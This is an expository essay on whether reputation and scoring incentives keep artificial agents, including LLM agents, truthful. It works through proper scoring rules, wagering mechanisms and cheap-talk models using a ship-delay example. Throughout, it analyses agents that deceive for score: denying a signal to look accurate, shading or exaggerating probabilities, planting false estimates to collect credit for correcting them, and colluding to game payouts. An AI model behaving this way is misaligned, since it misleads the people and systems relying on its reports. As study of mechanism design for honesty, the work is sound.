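# Reputation incentives and truthful information exchange among artificial agents

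## Agents, reports, reputation and what counts as truthful sharing

A reputation system is a program that records how reliable or well informed each member of a group has been and makes that record available to the others. Most people know such systems from online markets, where buyers rate sellers. The members can also be artificial agents, which are programs that search, buy, negotiate and send messages with little human supervision. Today they are often built on large language models. They can gain reputation for what they know and lose it for what they get wrong. The question is whether agents under these incentives tell each other the truth.

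This set-up already exists. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform where agents look up the community's opinion of a data source, service or tool before using it and submit a rating with evidence afterwards. Cairn combines the ratings with a statistical formula that gives old ratings less weight and produces cautious scores when there are few ratings. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes markets in which agents buy from, sell to and evaluate one another. An agent with a good reputation in such a market must choose between preserving it for future business and sacrificing it for one profitable act of misconduct.

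### An example with three agents

A wholesaler is waiting for a container ship and has to decide how many trucks to book. Three software agents predict whether the ship will be late: one reads port traffic, one reads weather data, and one reads messages from the carrier. They report to each other and to a fourth agent, the planner, which books the trucks. Each of the three has a reputation score, and the planner gives more weight to reports from agents with high scores.

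The state of the world here is whether the ship is late. The port agent's signal is what it privately learns about that state, and its report is what it tells the others, which may be a plain claim ("the ship will be late") or a probability. An assertion is a report that the agent backs with some of its reputation or money, and its stake is the amount it loses if the assertion is judged wrong. An agent's influence is the weight its reports get in what the others believe or decide. The evaluator is the person, other agent or fixed rule that updates the reputation scores.

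Suppose that 20 ships in 100 arrive late. Before any signal comes in, everybody believes a ship has a 20% chance of being late, which is the prior belief. The port agent's signal is a congestion alarm that goes off for 15 of the 20 late ships and 20 of the 80 punctual ones. Of these 35 alarms, 15 precede a late ship, so an alarm raises the probability of lateness from 20% to 15/35, or about 43%. This updated probability is the posterior belief, and the rule for calculating it is Bayes' rule.

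After an alarm, the port agent's best guess is still that the ship will be on time. If the planner accepts only a yes or a no, "on time" is the truthful answer, even though the alarm is evidence of lateness. Suppose the weather agent has an alarm of the same quality, with errors independent of the port agent's. If both alarms go off, the probability of lateness is about 69%, but two agents giving their honest best guesses will both tell the planner "on time". Had they reported their probabilities, the planner could have worked out the 69% itself. A report format that is too coarse can therefore lose information even when no agent has a motive to distort it.

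The expert's reputation enters the same calculation. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) gives a general formula in which the listener considers how probable the report would be if the event were going to happen, and how probable if it were not. Those two probabilities are the listener's model of the expert. Suppose the planner thinks poorly of the port agent and believes that its alarm goes off for only 12 of the 20 late ships and for 32 of the 80 punctual ones. The same alarm then raises the planner's estimate of the chance that the ship will be late from 20% to 27%, instead of to 43%. This assumes that the agent reports what it has seen. The Bayesian literature on expert opinion usually assumes this too, as Valsecchi points out, while game theorists study experts who choose their reports for gain. The two literatures have had surprisingly little contact.

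### What the reward attaches to

"Reward the agents for what they know" is an ambiguous instruction. The wholesaler could raise the port agent's score for holding information, say for every data feed the agent can show it has read. It could reward passing information on, by counting messages. It could reward being right, by comparing reports with the ship's actual arrival. Or it could reward being listened to, by counting how often the planner follows the agent's advice.

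Whether reputation gives an agent a reason to share truthfully depends on what earns the reputation. An agent that earns it for holding information gains nothing by sharing, and loses something if part of its standing comes from being the only one that knows. An agent that earns it for the number of messages it sends has a reason to send many, good or bad. An agent that earns it for being right has a reason to speak only in easy cases, unless it is penalized for staying silent. An agent that earns it for being listened to does best by saying whatever the planner will act on, which is the truth only to the extent that the planner can tell true reports from false ones.

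Economists have mostly studied how people acquire information separately from how they communicate it. Valsecchi's survey leaves out costly acquisition, treating it as part of the study of hidden effort. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) studies the two together. Its opening example is an investment banker who advises a chief executive on buying a firm and knows little about the firm's value until her research team investigates, at a cost.

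The choice can also be implicit in the details of an experiment. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), language-model agents hold information that other agents need for their tasks. Sending it costs nothing, the sender keeps its own copy, and it can send either the true value or a manipulated one. Every agent is instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole system. But an agent's own payoff comes only from the tasks it submits, the penalty for a manipulated value falls on the recipient, and there is no bonus for sending. The payoffs therefore reward an agent for having and using information, regardless of whether it passes any on or whether what it passes on is true.

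### False reports, bent reports and silence

A report is truthful if it matches what the agent believes, even if the belief is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of a man who says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction and believes it. He is not lying, even if there are none. It also describes a story by Sartre in which a prisoner who wants to mislead his guards tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner's report is untruthful even though it is correct. An evaluator that only compares reports with outcomes would mark down the mistaken man and reward the prisoner.

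The port agent's belief is easy to state because it is the 43% from the calculation. A language model displays no such number. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a model's answer to a factual question as its belief if nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive and it answers related questions consistently. The benchmark then puts the model under pressure and compares what it says with that belief. This comparison measures honesty, while comparing the belief with the facts measures accuracy. Experimenters can check whether a model's answers are consistent even if they disagree about whether it really believes anything.

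An honest error is a truthful report of a mistaken belief. For example, the port agent sincerely reports that the ship is unlikely to be late, and it arrives a day late. No incentive scheme can eliminate such errors, though a good one may encourage agents to look for better signals. Incentives might cause or prevent three other kinds of failure.

One is the outright false report: the alarm went off and the port agent tells the others that it did not.

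Another is the bent report, where an agent shifts its stated probability because of what others already expect. Suppose the port agent believes there is a 43% chance that a ship will be late. It might say 25% because everybody expects something near 20% and an outlier looks foolish if the ship arrives on time, or it might say 70% to stand out. Strictly speaking, this is also untruthful, but it deserves its own name because the distortion depends on others' expectations and is very hard to detect. A late ship is compatible with 25%, 43% and 70% alike, so an evaluator would need a long record to notice anything.

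The last is withholding, where the port agent keeps the alarm to itself and says nothing false. This is not lying on the standard definition, which requires a statement. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, also requires an insincere statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites dissenters who count silence with intent to deceive as a lie. Whichever definition is right, a test that checks only what an agent says will pass one that withholds everything. Ren and colleagues state that their benchmark measures false statements and leaves out omission.

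The traditional definition of lying also fits software poorly, because it says one can lie only to someone one takes to be a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists robots among those to whom one cannot lie. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) gives a definition that suits software better, since it doesn't require the recipient to be a person or the sender to intend to deceive. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes the state the sender believes to hold, true if its meaning includes that state, and the whole truth if its meaning includes nothing else. For example, "The ship will be between zero and thirty hours late" can be true while withholding nearly everything the sender knows about the delay.

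### Cheap talk and partial communication

Game theorists explain agents' choices by specifying what each agent gains from each outcome. This gain is the agent's payoff, which may be money, reputation or a training reward. Saying that an agent "wants" something means only that it would raise the agent's payoff, without any claim about the agent's psychology. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

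Much of the theory concerns cheap talk, in which sending a message doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff and nobody can verify the message when it is sent. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Cheap Talk* that one outcome is always possible, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to what it knows, the receiver ignores them, and neither can do better by changing course alone. Economists call this babbling, and it is an equilibrium even when both sides would be better off with informative messages. If the sender and receiver have identical interests, they can also share everything.

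Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens in between, when the two want similar but not identical things. The sender then in effect divides the possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval the true one lies in, because the receiver would have reason to distrust anything more exact. The closer their preferences, the more the best such equilibrium conveys. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

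Suppose the ship's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 hours. The planner wants to plan for the true delay, while the port agent, which belongs to a trucking firm, wants the planner to allow an hour and a half more. Each agent's loss is the square of the difference between the planned delay and the one it wants. If the planner believed exact figures, the port agent would add an hour and a half to each, the planner would learn to subtract it, and exact figures would lose their meaning. The most informative equilibrium has three messages, "under 4 hours", "4 to 14 hours" and "over 14 hours", and the planner responds to each with the midpoint, 2, 9 or 22 hours. A port agent that knows the delay is exactly 4 hours would like a plan for 5.5, which is equally far from 2 and 9, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The intervals get longer towards the top because the port agent is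 biased upwards, so its claims of long delays have to be vaguer to be believable. If the bias grows to 7.5 hours, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the messages tell the planner nothing about the delay.

The conflict of interest in this model makes the sender's messages less detailed. Sobel observes that the sender can be read as honest but incomplete in every equilibrium. Messages that are all literally false could also convey the same information, as long as the receiver knows how to decode them.

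*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a second classic family of models, in which the receiver can verify what it hears, so agents can withhold information but not lie. A port agent that has to attach a tamper-proof log of its alarm is an example. The two families are the ends of a continuum. An agent with a stake falls between them, because it can still make a false assertion but may be penalized for it.

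The designer of a reputation system wants rules under which agents choose to be truthful. A mechanism, meaning a set of rules for scoring or paying agents, is incentive-compatible if truthful reporting is each agent's best choice, at least when the others report truthfully. Some mechanisms make truth the best choice whatever the others do, but many give only the weaker guarantee. Under those, a group that has settled into babbling (sending uninformative reports) may have no reason to stop.

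### Three views and where they part

In the trucking example, the port agent cares about what the planner does. Valsecchi distinguishes such experts from those who care only about how capable an evaluator thinks they are. Reputation systems create the second kind. Opinions differ on whether these agents will be honest, even though they have no conflict of interest over the trucks.

One view is that agents do best by reporting honestly if their reputation comes from a proper scoring rule, a formula that scores a stated probability against the outcome and gives the highest expected score for stating one's real belief. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a second view, that an expert who wants to seem accurate will typically not want to reveal its signal truthfully and can credibly convey only part of what it knows. A third view is that a designer can keep agents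 honest without ever observing the truth by using peer prediction, which rewards each agent according to how its report relates to another agent's report.

Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the evaluator. With a proper scoring rule the evaluator sees the outcome and applies a formula fixed in advance. The evaluator in Ottaviani and Sørensen sees the outcome too, but draws its own conclusions about how good the expert's information was. In peer prediction it has only the reports. The remaining points of difference are more practical:

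- whether a reward for acquiring knowledge is also a reward for sharing it;
- whether agents that would be truthful if scored alone start to misreport when they compete for attention or rank;
- whether the threat of losing reputation deters false claims that nobody can verify;
- whether reputation still means anything once agents manipulate the ratings behind it.

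## The view that honesty pays when reputation is a proper score of each report

Suppose the wholesaler records the port agent's stated probability, waits for the ship, and then changes the agent's reputation by a formula everybody knew in advance. Nobody has to judge whether the agent is clever or sincere. If the formula is a proper scoring rule, honesty is the agent's best choice whatever the other agents do, because their reports don't affect its score. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, points out that weather forecasters, economic forecasters and risk analysts widely use such rules and get informative probabilities from them.

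### Why the best report is the believed one

The quadratic score, or Brier score, is one minus the squared distance between the report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the ship is late and 0 if it is on time. A report of 43% earns 1 − 0.57² = 0.675 if the ship is late and 1 − 0.43² = 0.815 if it is on time.

Let p be the probability the agent believes and q the one it reports. Its expected score is

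p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The report appears only in the last term, which is zero when q equals p and lowers the score otherwise. The agent can change the term p(1 − p) only by learning more about the ship. The formula also gives the loss from the distorted reports described earlier. If the port agent believes the probability is 43% but reports 25%, it loses about 0.03 points on average, and if it reports 70%, it loses about 0.07.

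The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to whatever happened. An agent that believes the probability is p and reports q has an expected score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This rises as q approaches p from either side, so the honest report is again the best one. An agent that reports 0% for something that then happens loses one point under the quadratic rule but an infinite amount under the logarithmic one, which is a problem if agents have only a finite reputation to lose. The quadratic rule also treats errors in both directions alike, so an agent that believes 43% has the same expected score whether it reports 33% or 53%. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) proves that among smooth rules only the quadratic family has an expected score that always falls as the report moves further from the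 true probability.

It is easy to choose a formula that looks just as sensible but doesn't reward honest reports. If the score is one minus the distance between report and outcome, without the square, the expected score is a straight line in the report q, so an agent that believes the probability is 43% does best by reporting 0%.

### Why an ordinary bet loses the agent's confidence

The obvious way to put reputation at risk is a bet at even odds. The agent makes a claim and stakes r points on it, gaining r if the claim turns out right and losing r if it turns out wrong. If the agent believes the claim with probability p, its expected gain is

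p × r − (1 − p) × r = r(2p − 1).

The average gain is positive for every p above one half and grows in proportion to r. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average gain, therefore stakes everything it has whether p is 55% or 95%, and the planner sees the same claim with the same stake in both cases.

In the trucking example, nobody can tell from the port agent's assertions whether the alarm rang. "On time" is the better bet even after an alarm, and it is a still better bet without one, when the chance of lateness is 5 in 65, or about 8%. The agent therefore stakes its whole reputation on "on time" every day.

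Lambert and colleagues find the same problem in racetrack betting pools, where winners divide the losers' money. An agent's best bet in those pools also depends on how much others have put on each outcome. Even after they change the payouts to remove that dependence, someone who gives an outcome a 60% chance still places the same bet as someone who gives it a 90% chance.

Risk aversion would help. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its reputation stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of it, where p is its belief. That is 10% at a belief of 55% and 90% at a belief of 95%. The planner could then infer an agent's confidence from its stake if it knew how risk-averse the agent was, but it usually won't know this.

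### Weighted-score wagering

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, solve this by having each agent submit two numbers, a probability and a stake. After the outcome is known, each agent receives

gain = stake × (own score − stake-weighted average score of all agents).

Suppose A stakes 10 points on a probability of 80% and B stakes 30 on a probability of 50%, with the quadratic score. If the event happens, A scores 0.96 and B scores 0.75. The weighted average is (10 × 0.96 + 30 × 0.75)/40 = 0.8025, so A gains 10 × 0.1575 = 1.575 points and B loses the same amount. If the event doesn't happen, A scores 0.36, the average is 0.6525 and A loses 2.925. If A really believes 80%, these are its options:

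| A's report | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it does not | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.575 | −2.925 | 0.675 |
| 100% | 1.875 | −5.625 | 0.375 |

Honest reporting is still A's best strategy even though its own score enters the average. That score has a weight of only 10/40, so A's gain simplifies to 7.5 × (A's score − B's score). A can't affect B's score, so it can only try to raise its own, and because the score is proper, honest reporting maximises that score on average. Exaggerating to 100% lowers A's gain by 7.5 × 0.2² = 0.3 points on average.

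The gains and losses always add up to zero, because the sum of each agent's stake times its score equals the total stake times the stake-weighted average score. The mechanism is budget-balanced, so the operator never has to create reputation to reward honesty. Reputation moves from agents with poor forecasts to agents with good ones.

Lambert and colleagues also show that, among mechanisms with smooth payouts, only weighted-score wagering balances its budget, is truthful, treats all agents alike, never rewards one agent for another's improvement, and pays the same whether an agent keeps its stake in one account or spreads it over several. As a result, if A reports 80%, it can lose at most 6.4 of its 10 points however well the others do, and no agent can gain more than it staked. A variant closer to the racetrack pools allows unlimited returns, but it isn't truthful.

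Three weaknesses matter for a reputation system. The first is that the stake still carries almost no information. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, note that an agent's best stake is zero if it expects to do worse than the average and the maximum allowed if it expects to do better. This is the same all-or-nothing bet as before, but it does less harm because the agent now states its probability separately.

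Another is that truthfulness depends on each agent sticking to its belief even if it could see what the others do. Lambert and colleagues work out a case where it doesn't. One agent knows nothing about an event and believes 50%, while another sometimes gets decisive evidence that the event won't happen, and stakes only then. The first agent can't see the stakes when it reports, but it knows the pot is larger when the event won't happen, and its own score counts for more in a larger pot. It therefore lowers its report to 42/85, or about 49%. The bias is small and shrinks as the number of agents grows, but it results from balancing the budget. An operator that wants honesty to be best whatever the others do therefore has to give up exact balance, for example by paying each agent its own score.

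Agents can still earn reputation without knowing anything about the event. Chen, Devanur and colleagues observe in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that when others disagree, a report within a certain range guarantees a gain. Suppose B reports 20%, C reports 80%, A reports 50%, and each stakes 10 points. Whether or not the event occurs, A scores 0.75 and the average of the three scores is 0.69, so A is certain to collect 0.6 points. Nobody has lied, but the planner can infer from A's rising reputation only that B and C disagree, not whether A has a useful signal.

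Luo and colleagues change the formula to deal with all three. They compare an agent's score only with the scores of the other agents, leaving its own out, and charge it for large stakes:

gain = stake × (own score − others' average score − c × stake),

where c is a constant set by the designer. The agent's best stake is now its expected advantage over the others divided by 2c. With c = 0.005, agent A at a belief of 80% expects to score 0.84 against B's 0.75 and stakes 9 points. At a belief of 55% it expects to beat B by only 0.0025 and stakes a quarter of a point. A second version scores the average of the others' predictions instead of averaging their scores, which removes the guaranteed gain: B and C together average 50%, and A's 50% earns nothing. Both versions give up exact budget balance. With that value of c, the operator might have to add as much as 50 points on a single question.

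In one experiment with language models, four copies of a medical model answered biomedical questions, and one copy, chosen at random each time, received the relevant research abstract. A small network attached to each copy learned to set that copy's stake from its internal state. Averaging the four predictions equally gave the right answer 72% of the time. Weighting them by confidence gave 79%, and weighting them by the learned stakes gave 87%, about what the copy with the abstract achieved alone. Confidence can be a bad guide to which copy knows more. In a synthetic forecasting task where evidence often made the informed copy less certain, weighting by confidence ranked that copy last, while the learned stakes always ranked it first.

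This is good evidence that models can learn to stake more when they know more, but not that they are honest. The researchers froze the models' predictions and trained only the stakes, so no model could learn to misreport a probability, and the case for truthful predictions still rests on the theorem.

### Market scoring rules

In all these mechanisms the agents report once and at the same time. Agents that exchange messages speak one after another, so later ones can use what earlier ones have said. Hanson's market scoring rule is designed for sequential reports. The rule keeps a current estimate, which any agent may replace with its own. Once the outcome is known, an agent receives the score of its own report minus the score of the report it replaced.

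Say the planner starts the estimate for the ship at the base rate of 20%. The port agent's alarm goes off and it moves the estimate to 43%. The weather agent reads this, combines it with its own alarm and moves the estimate to 69%. With the quadratic score they receive:

| Agent | Change of estimate | Gain if the ship is late | Gain if it is on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 20% to 43% | 0.315 | −0.145 |
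| Weather | 43% to 69% | 0.229 | −0.291 |
| Both together | 20% to 69% | 0.544 | −0.436 |

An agent can't change the score of the report it replaces, so it maximises its gain by maximising its own score. A single report is therefore honest for the same reason as before. An agent with nothing to add leaves the estimate alone and gains nothing, so agents can't build a reputation by speaking only in easy cases, where they would repeat what everybody already knows.

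The operator's total bill depends only on the first and last estimates and doesn't grow with the number of agents in between. With the logarithmic version, the operator's expected cost is at most the entropy (uncertainty) of its starting estimate multiplied by the scale of the payments. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) explains that the rule works even when few people take part, as an ordinary scoring rule, and becomes an automated market maker when many do.

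However, an agent that gets more than one turn may have reason to delay revealing what it knows or to spread false beliefs, as work cited by Lambert and colleagues shows for traders in such markets. The port agent could move the estimate to 10% despite its alarm, let the weather agent build on that, and then earn credit for correcting the error. Giving each agent a single turn prevents this, but it also stops agents from reporting what they learn later.

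An agent may also have too little reputation to report its full belief. If the port agent has only 0.05 points to lose, it can't move the estimate from 20% to 43%, because it could lose 0.145 points by doing so. It can go only as far as 30%, and the planner may mistake 30% for its belief. With two outcomes the agent at least moves the estimate toward its belief, but with more than two even that is uncertain. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) defines a stricter condition, under which the best report an agent has enough reputation to make always lies between the current estimate and its belief, as near to the belief as possible, and points out that a rule can be proper without meeting this condition. A newcomer with good information and no reputation is most likely to hit this limit.

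### An observed outcome

The argument so far assumes that the evaluator sees what happened. Whether scoring can keep agents honest about claims that nobody will ever check is a separate question. Even when an event can be checked, such as a ship's arrival, an agent's score depends on what the evaluator records, which can differ from the truth.

Suppose the evaluator records the wrong outcome one time in ten. An agent that is 95% sure of a delay should expect the record to show one with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, so it maximises its expected score by reporting 86%. If the errors are random and the planner knows how often they occur, it can correct for them. This is much harder if the evaluator is, for instance, another language model that tends to accept certain kinds of argument. A proper scoring rule then gives the agents an incentive to predict the evaluator's verdict as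 accurately as they can.

### Reputation that counts in proportion to the score

The derivation shows that honesty maximises the expected score. An agent that cares about something else will maximise that instead, unless it increases linearly with the score. Lambert and colleagues defend this assumption of linearity for small amounts of money, where doubling a gain roughly doubles its value. The assumption is less safe for reputation, because the designer decides what consequences follow from each score.

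Even with a proper score, the way the evaluator updates reputation can reward misreporting. If the evaluator adds each score to a running total, or multiplies the reputation by a factor that is linear in the score, honesty maximises the agent's expected reputation after the report. But a common type of learning algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by an exponential of its score. If the factor is e raised to the quadratic score, an agent that believes an event is 80% likely maximises its expected weight by reporting about 90%.

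Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study this problem for experts who want to maximise their credibility with an algorithm that combines their predictions. They show that designing a truthful algorithm is closely related to designing a proper scoring rule. Designing a truthful algorithm is easy if the designer measures the algorithm's own errors by squared distance. With absolute distance, no algorithm, truthful or not, can bring its average error down to that of the best expert in the long run, although this is possible when the experts are honest. So a designer who wants honest experts isn't entirely free to choose how to measure error.

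Reputation thresholds weaken the incentive to report honestly even more. Suppose the planner consults only agents whose reputation is above a fixed level, and the port agent cares only about being consulted next month. It has one report left this month, and it believes the ship has a 43% chance of being late. An honest report will score 0.675 if the ship is late and 0.815 if it is on time.

If the agent is slightly behind and needs a score of 0.9 to clear the bar, an honest report of 43% is certain to fail. A report of 30% scores 0.91 if the ship is on time, which the agent believes is 57% likely, so it understates the risk of delay. If the agent is slightly ahead and needs only 0.7, an honest report fails if the ship is late, which is 43% likely. A report of 50% scores 0.75 whether or not the ship is late, so the agent overstates the risk. The agent therefore reports 30% or 50% from the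 same signal, depending on its reputation, and the planner doesn't get the 43% it needs in either case. These distortions lower the agent's expected score by only 0.017 and 0.005 points, respectively.

Prizes for the top few agents work like a threshold that depends on how well the other agents score. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, an essay about online forecasting tournaments, argues that finishing among the top forecasters is a different goal from being accurate, and that the two goals differ more when there are fewer questions. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, look for single-prize contests that still keep reports truthful.

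A planner that uses a simple threshold can easily restore the incentive to be honest by instead consulting the port agent with a probability equal to its score. The agent's chance of being consulted is then 75.5% if it honestly reports 43%, compared with 75.0% if it reports 50% and 73.8% if it reports 30%. The drawback is that the planner will sometimes ignore a good agent and sometimes listen to a bad one.

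### Reports that change the outcome

A forecaster of the weather can't make it rain. An agent whose reports other agents act on may well bring about what it predicts.

Suppose the terminal also reads the port agent's reports and gives the ship's berth to another vessel whenever the reported chance of delay is above 50%. The ship will be late with probability 90% if it loses the berth and 30% if it keeps it. The port agent can now report 30%, for an expected score of 0.79, or 90%, for an expected score of 0.91. Either report gives the correct probability and is truthful in the sense that it matches what the agent believes once it has made the report. The 90% report scores higher, even though it makes a delay more likely, because the expected quadratic score of an accurate report is higher when the outcome is easier to predict.

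The designer can avoid this by scoring only predictions that nobody acts on before the outcome, or only agents with little individual influence. Both are hard to reconcile with using reputation to decide whom to listen to, because the agents with the best scores then get the most influence over events.

### Agents that gain from what others believe

Hanson requires that the agent's other interests not depend on the event. A firm that loses money when ships are late might insure itself by betting on lateness, and its bets would then reflect both its beliefs and its need for insurance. An interest in what others believe distorts reports in a similar way, and the size of the distortion can be calculated for the quadratic score.

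Go back to the port agent that belongs to a trucking firm and profits when the planner expects delays. Let k be the value to the agent of one point of score, and let g be what the firm would gain if the report rose from 0% to 100%, with the gain spread evenly over that range. The agent maximises g × q − k × (q − p)², and its best report is

q = p + g/(2k).

If a point of score is worth 100 euros and the firm stands to gain 40 euros, the port agent adds 20 percentage points and reports 63% for a belief of 43%. The planner would have to make each point of score worth 1,000 euros to reduce the exaggeration to 2 percentage points, and no finite value would eliminate it. The score is almost flat near the truth (an error of one percentage point lowers it by 0.0001 points), so even a tiny outside interest shifts a report slightly.

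This is still better than cheap talk, where exact figures lost their meaning. The rising penalty limits the exaggeration to 20 percentage points, and a planner that knows g and k can subtract those points from the report. The subtraction fails only for beliefs above 80%, which all produce a report of 100%.

Agents can also care about each other's scores, for example because they have the same owner. Lambert and colleagues write that a group maximises its joint payout only when every member is truthful, but *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) finds that weighted-score wagering and market scoring rules are truthful only for agents acting alone, not for agents that cooperate. The result depends on whether the members agree about the probability. If they do, each of them should report it. But suppose one believes 20% and the other 80%. Whatever the outcome, their quadratic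 scores add up to 1.32 if they report honestly and 1.5 if both report 50%. The owner collects the difference without risk, and the planner sees identical reports from agents that strongly disagree.

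## The view that wanting to look well informed makes agents misreport

A proper score comes from a formula that the wholesaler announces in advance, but many evaluators don't announce a formula. A manager who reads an analyst's forecast and later sees what happened judges how good the analyst's information was. An agent that decides which other agents to trust may do the same. Ottaviani and Sørensen study an expert who cares only about this judgment, and explain why such an expert usually can't be fully honest.

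### An evaluator that infers ability

In the model, an expert of ability t receives a signal s about the state x, and the signal is more informative when ability is higher. Neither the expert nor the evaluator knows t, but they share the same prior beliefs about t and x. The expert sends a report m, which is cheap talk. The evaluator then observes x and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about t from m and x. This update relies on a conjecture about how the expert turns signals into reports, which is correct in equilibrium.

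Let W(m|x) be the value to the expert of the reputation it ends up with after report m and state x. The expert doesn't know the state when it reports, so it weights each possible reputation by its own belief q(x|s):

V(m|s) = sum over all states x of W(m|x) × q(x|s).

The agent sends whichever report makes V largest. The expected score in the previous section had the same form, but a designer had chosen the payoffs so that the honest report maximized it. Here W follows from Bayes' rule, and nothing guarantees that the honest report maximizes V.

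### The port agent denies its alarm

Suppose the port agent has either a good alarm, which is right 80% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 60% of the time. Each is equally likely, and neither the agent nor the planner knows which one the agent has. (In Ottaviani and Sørensen's notation, these are abilities t of 0.6 and 0.2, and a signal is right with probability (1 + t)/2.) As before, 20% of ships are late. The planner asks the agent whether its alarm went off and at first believes the answer.

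If the answer matches what the ship then does, the planner raises its estimate of the probability that the alarm is good from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. If it doesn't match, the estimate falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33%.

Now the alarm goes off. On average such alarms are right 70% of the time, so the probability of a late ship rises from 20% to 37%, and the agent still thinks it 63% likely that the ship will be on time. Its expected reputation is

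- 0.37 × 57% + 0.63 × 33% = 42% if it admits the alarm,
- 0.63 × 57% + 0.37 × 33% = 48% if it denies it.

The agent therefore denies that the alarm sounded. When the alarm is silent, the agent is 90% sure that the ship will be on time and truthfully reports no alarm, so the planner hears "no alarm" every day. Once the planner understands this, it learns nothing about the ship or the agent from the answer. It can no longer distinguish a 37% risk of lateness from a 10% risk, and the agent's reputation stays at 50% whatever happens.

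Asking "late or on time?" instead wouldn't help, since the agent's honest best guess is "on time" with or without the alarm.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium in this example only if the prior probability of lateness is between 30% and 70%. In general, the limits are (1 − average ability)/2 and (1 + average ability)/2. Within this range, an agent with a surprising signal still thinks the signal is more likely right than wrong, so reporting it is also the best way to look accurate. Other equilibria exist within the range too. If ships are on time 60% of the time, one is babbling, and in another an agent whose alarm went off reports it two-thirds of the time. Outside the range, babbling is the only equilibrium outcome.

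### Why full honesty almost always fails

When there are only two possible signals, an agent can strictly prefer to tell the truth, because the only lie available is a big one. Most signals can take many values, which makes small lies possible. For example, if the port agent's signal is an estimated delay in hours, the agent can report a slightly different number.

If the planner takes every reported estimate at face value, the agent's reputation depends on the estimate it reports and the actual delay. Given its own signal, the agent can work out which report gives it the best reputation on average. Honesty is an equilibrium only if that report matches the signal, for every signal the agent might receive. The slope of V must therefore be zero at the honest report, whether the signal is 3 hours, 3.1 hours, or any other value.

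Nothing in the set-up guarantees that all these conditions for honesty hold together. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that even if they hold for some prior belief and some way of valuing reputation, an arbitrarily small change to that pair can break them, while small changes don't restore honesty where it fails. The only general exception is when the signal and the outcome together give no information about ability, so there is no reputation to gain or lose.

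They describe two special cases in which agents still report honestly. In the first, the signal is either exactly right or pure noise, and the state can take any value in a continuous range. An agent with a signal of 7.38 hours then knows that 7.38 has some chance of being exactly right, while any other number has none. In the second, nobody expects one value more than another. An example might be the minute of the hour at which a ship docks, if all sixty minutes are equally likely. The agent then does best by naming the minute its signal indicates.

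An agent may also hold information that doesn't reflect its ability, such as a notice from the carrier that any agent could have read. In one equilibrium, the agent reports this information truthfully and reveals nothing about its own judgement. But if it also conveys any information about its judgement, it no longer reports the notice truthfully either, because the notice changes what the planner expects and therefore which judgements will look good.

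### Which way the reports bend

An agent that doesn't know its own ability typically shades its report towards what everyone expects. A surprising signal is more likely than an ordinary one to be noise, so reporting one suggests poor information. Suppose everyone expects a delay of 10 hours, the port agent's instrument reads 22, and the agent gives the two figures equal weight, so its own best estimate is 16. If the uncertainties follow bell curves and the planner expects raw readings, the agent does best by claiming that the instrument read 16. A trusting planner would average this with the expected 10 hours and plan for 13, which discounts the reading a second time.

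When agents know their own ability, their incentive to misreport depends on what the evaluator thinks they are reporting. If the evaluator expects raw signals, agents still have an incentive to shift their reports towards what was expected, though in Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples this incentive is weaker for abler agents. If the evaluator expects honest posterior beliefs, agents exaggerate instead, because better information leads to more extreme beliefs and an extreme belief therefore looks like a sign of good information.

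The two kinds of alarm show this too. Suppose 30% of ships are late and the agent knows whether its alarm is good or poor. When a good alarm goes off, the ship has a 63% chance of being late, compared with 39% for a poor one. If the planner expects honest best guesses, it will expect only agents with good alarms to say "late". The planner will then conclude that any agent who says "late" has a good alarm, even if the ship arrives on time, so every agent would like to say it.

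In the most informative equilibrium, an agent with a good alarm always reports when it goes off, while an agent with a poor alarm does so only sometimes. This holds even when only 20% of ships are late, a case in which an agent that didn't know how good its alarm was could convey nothing. Knowing the alarm's quality therefore makes some communication possible, but it also gives the agent a new reason to misreport.

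These are the misreports an agent would be tempted to make to an evaluator that trusts it. A fully rational evaluator discounts what it hears, so it isn't fooled on average, but it learns less than it would from truthful reports. Evaluators that never work out how agents behave will also end up with biased beliefs.

### Direction without strength

How much information is lost depends on the signals. In *Professional advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) solve a version in which the signal favours one of two states with continuously varying strength. No equilibrium in this version has more than two informative messages, so the planner can learn which state the agent's information favours but not how strongly.

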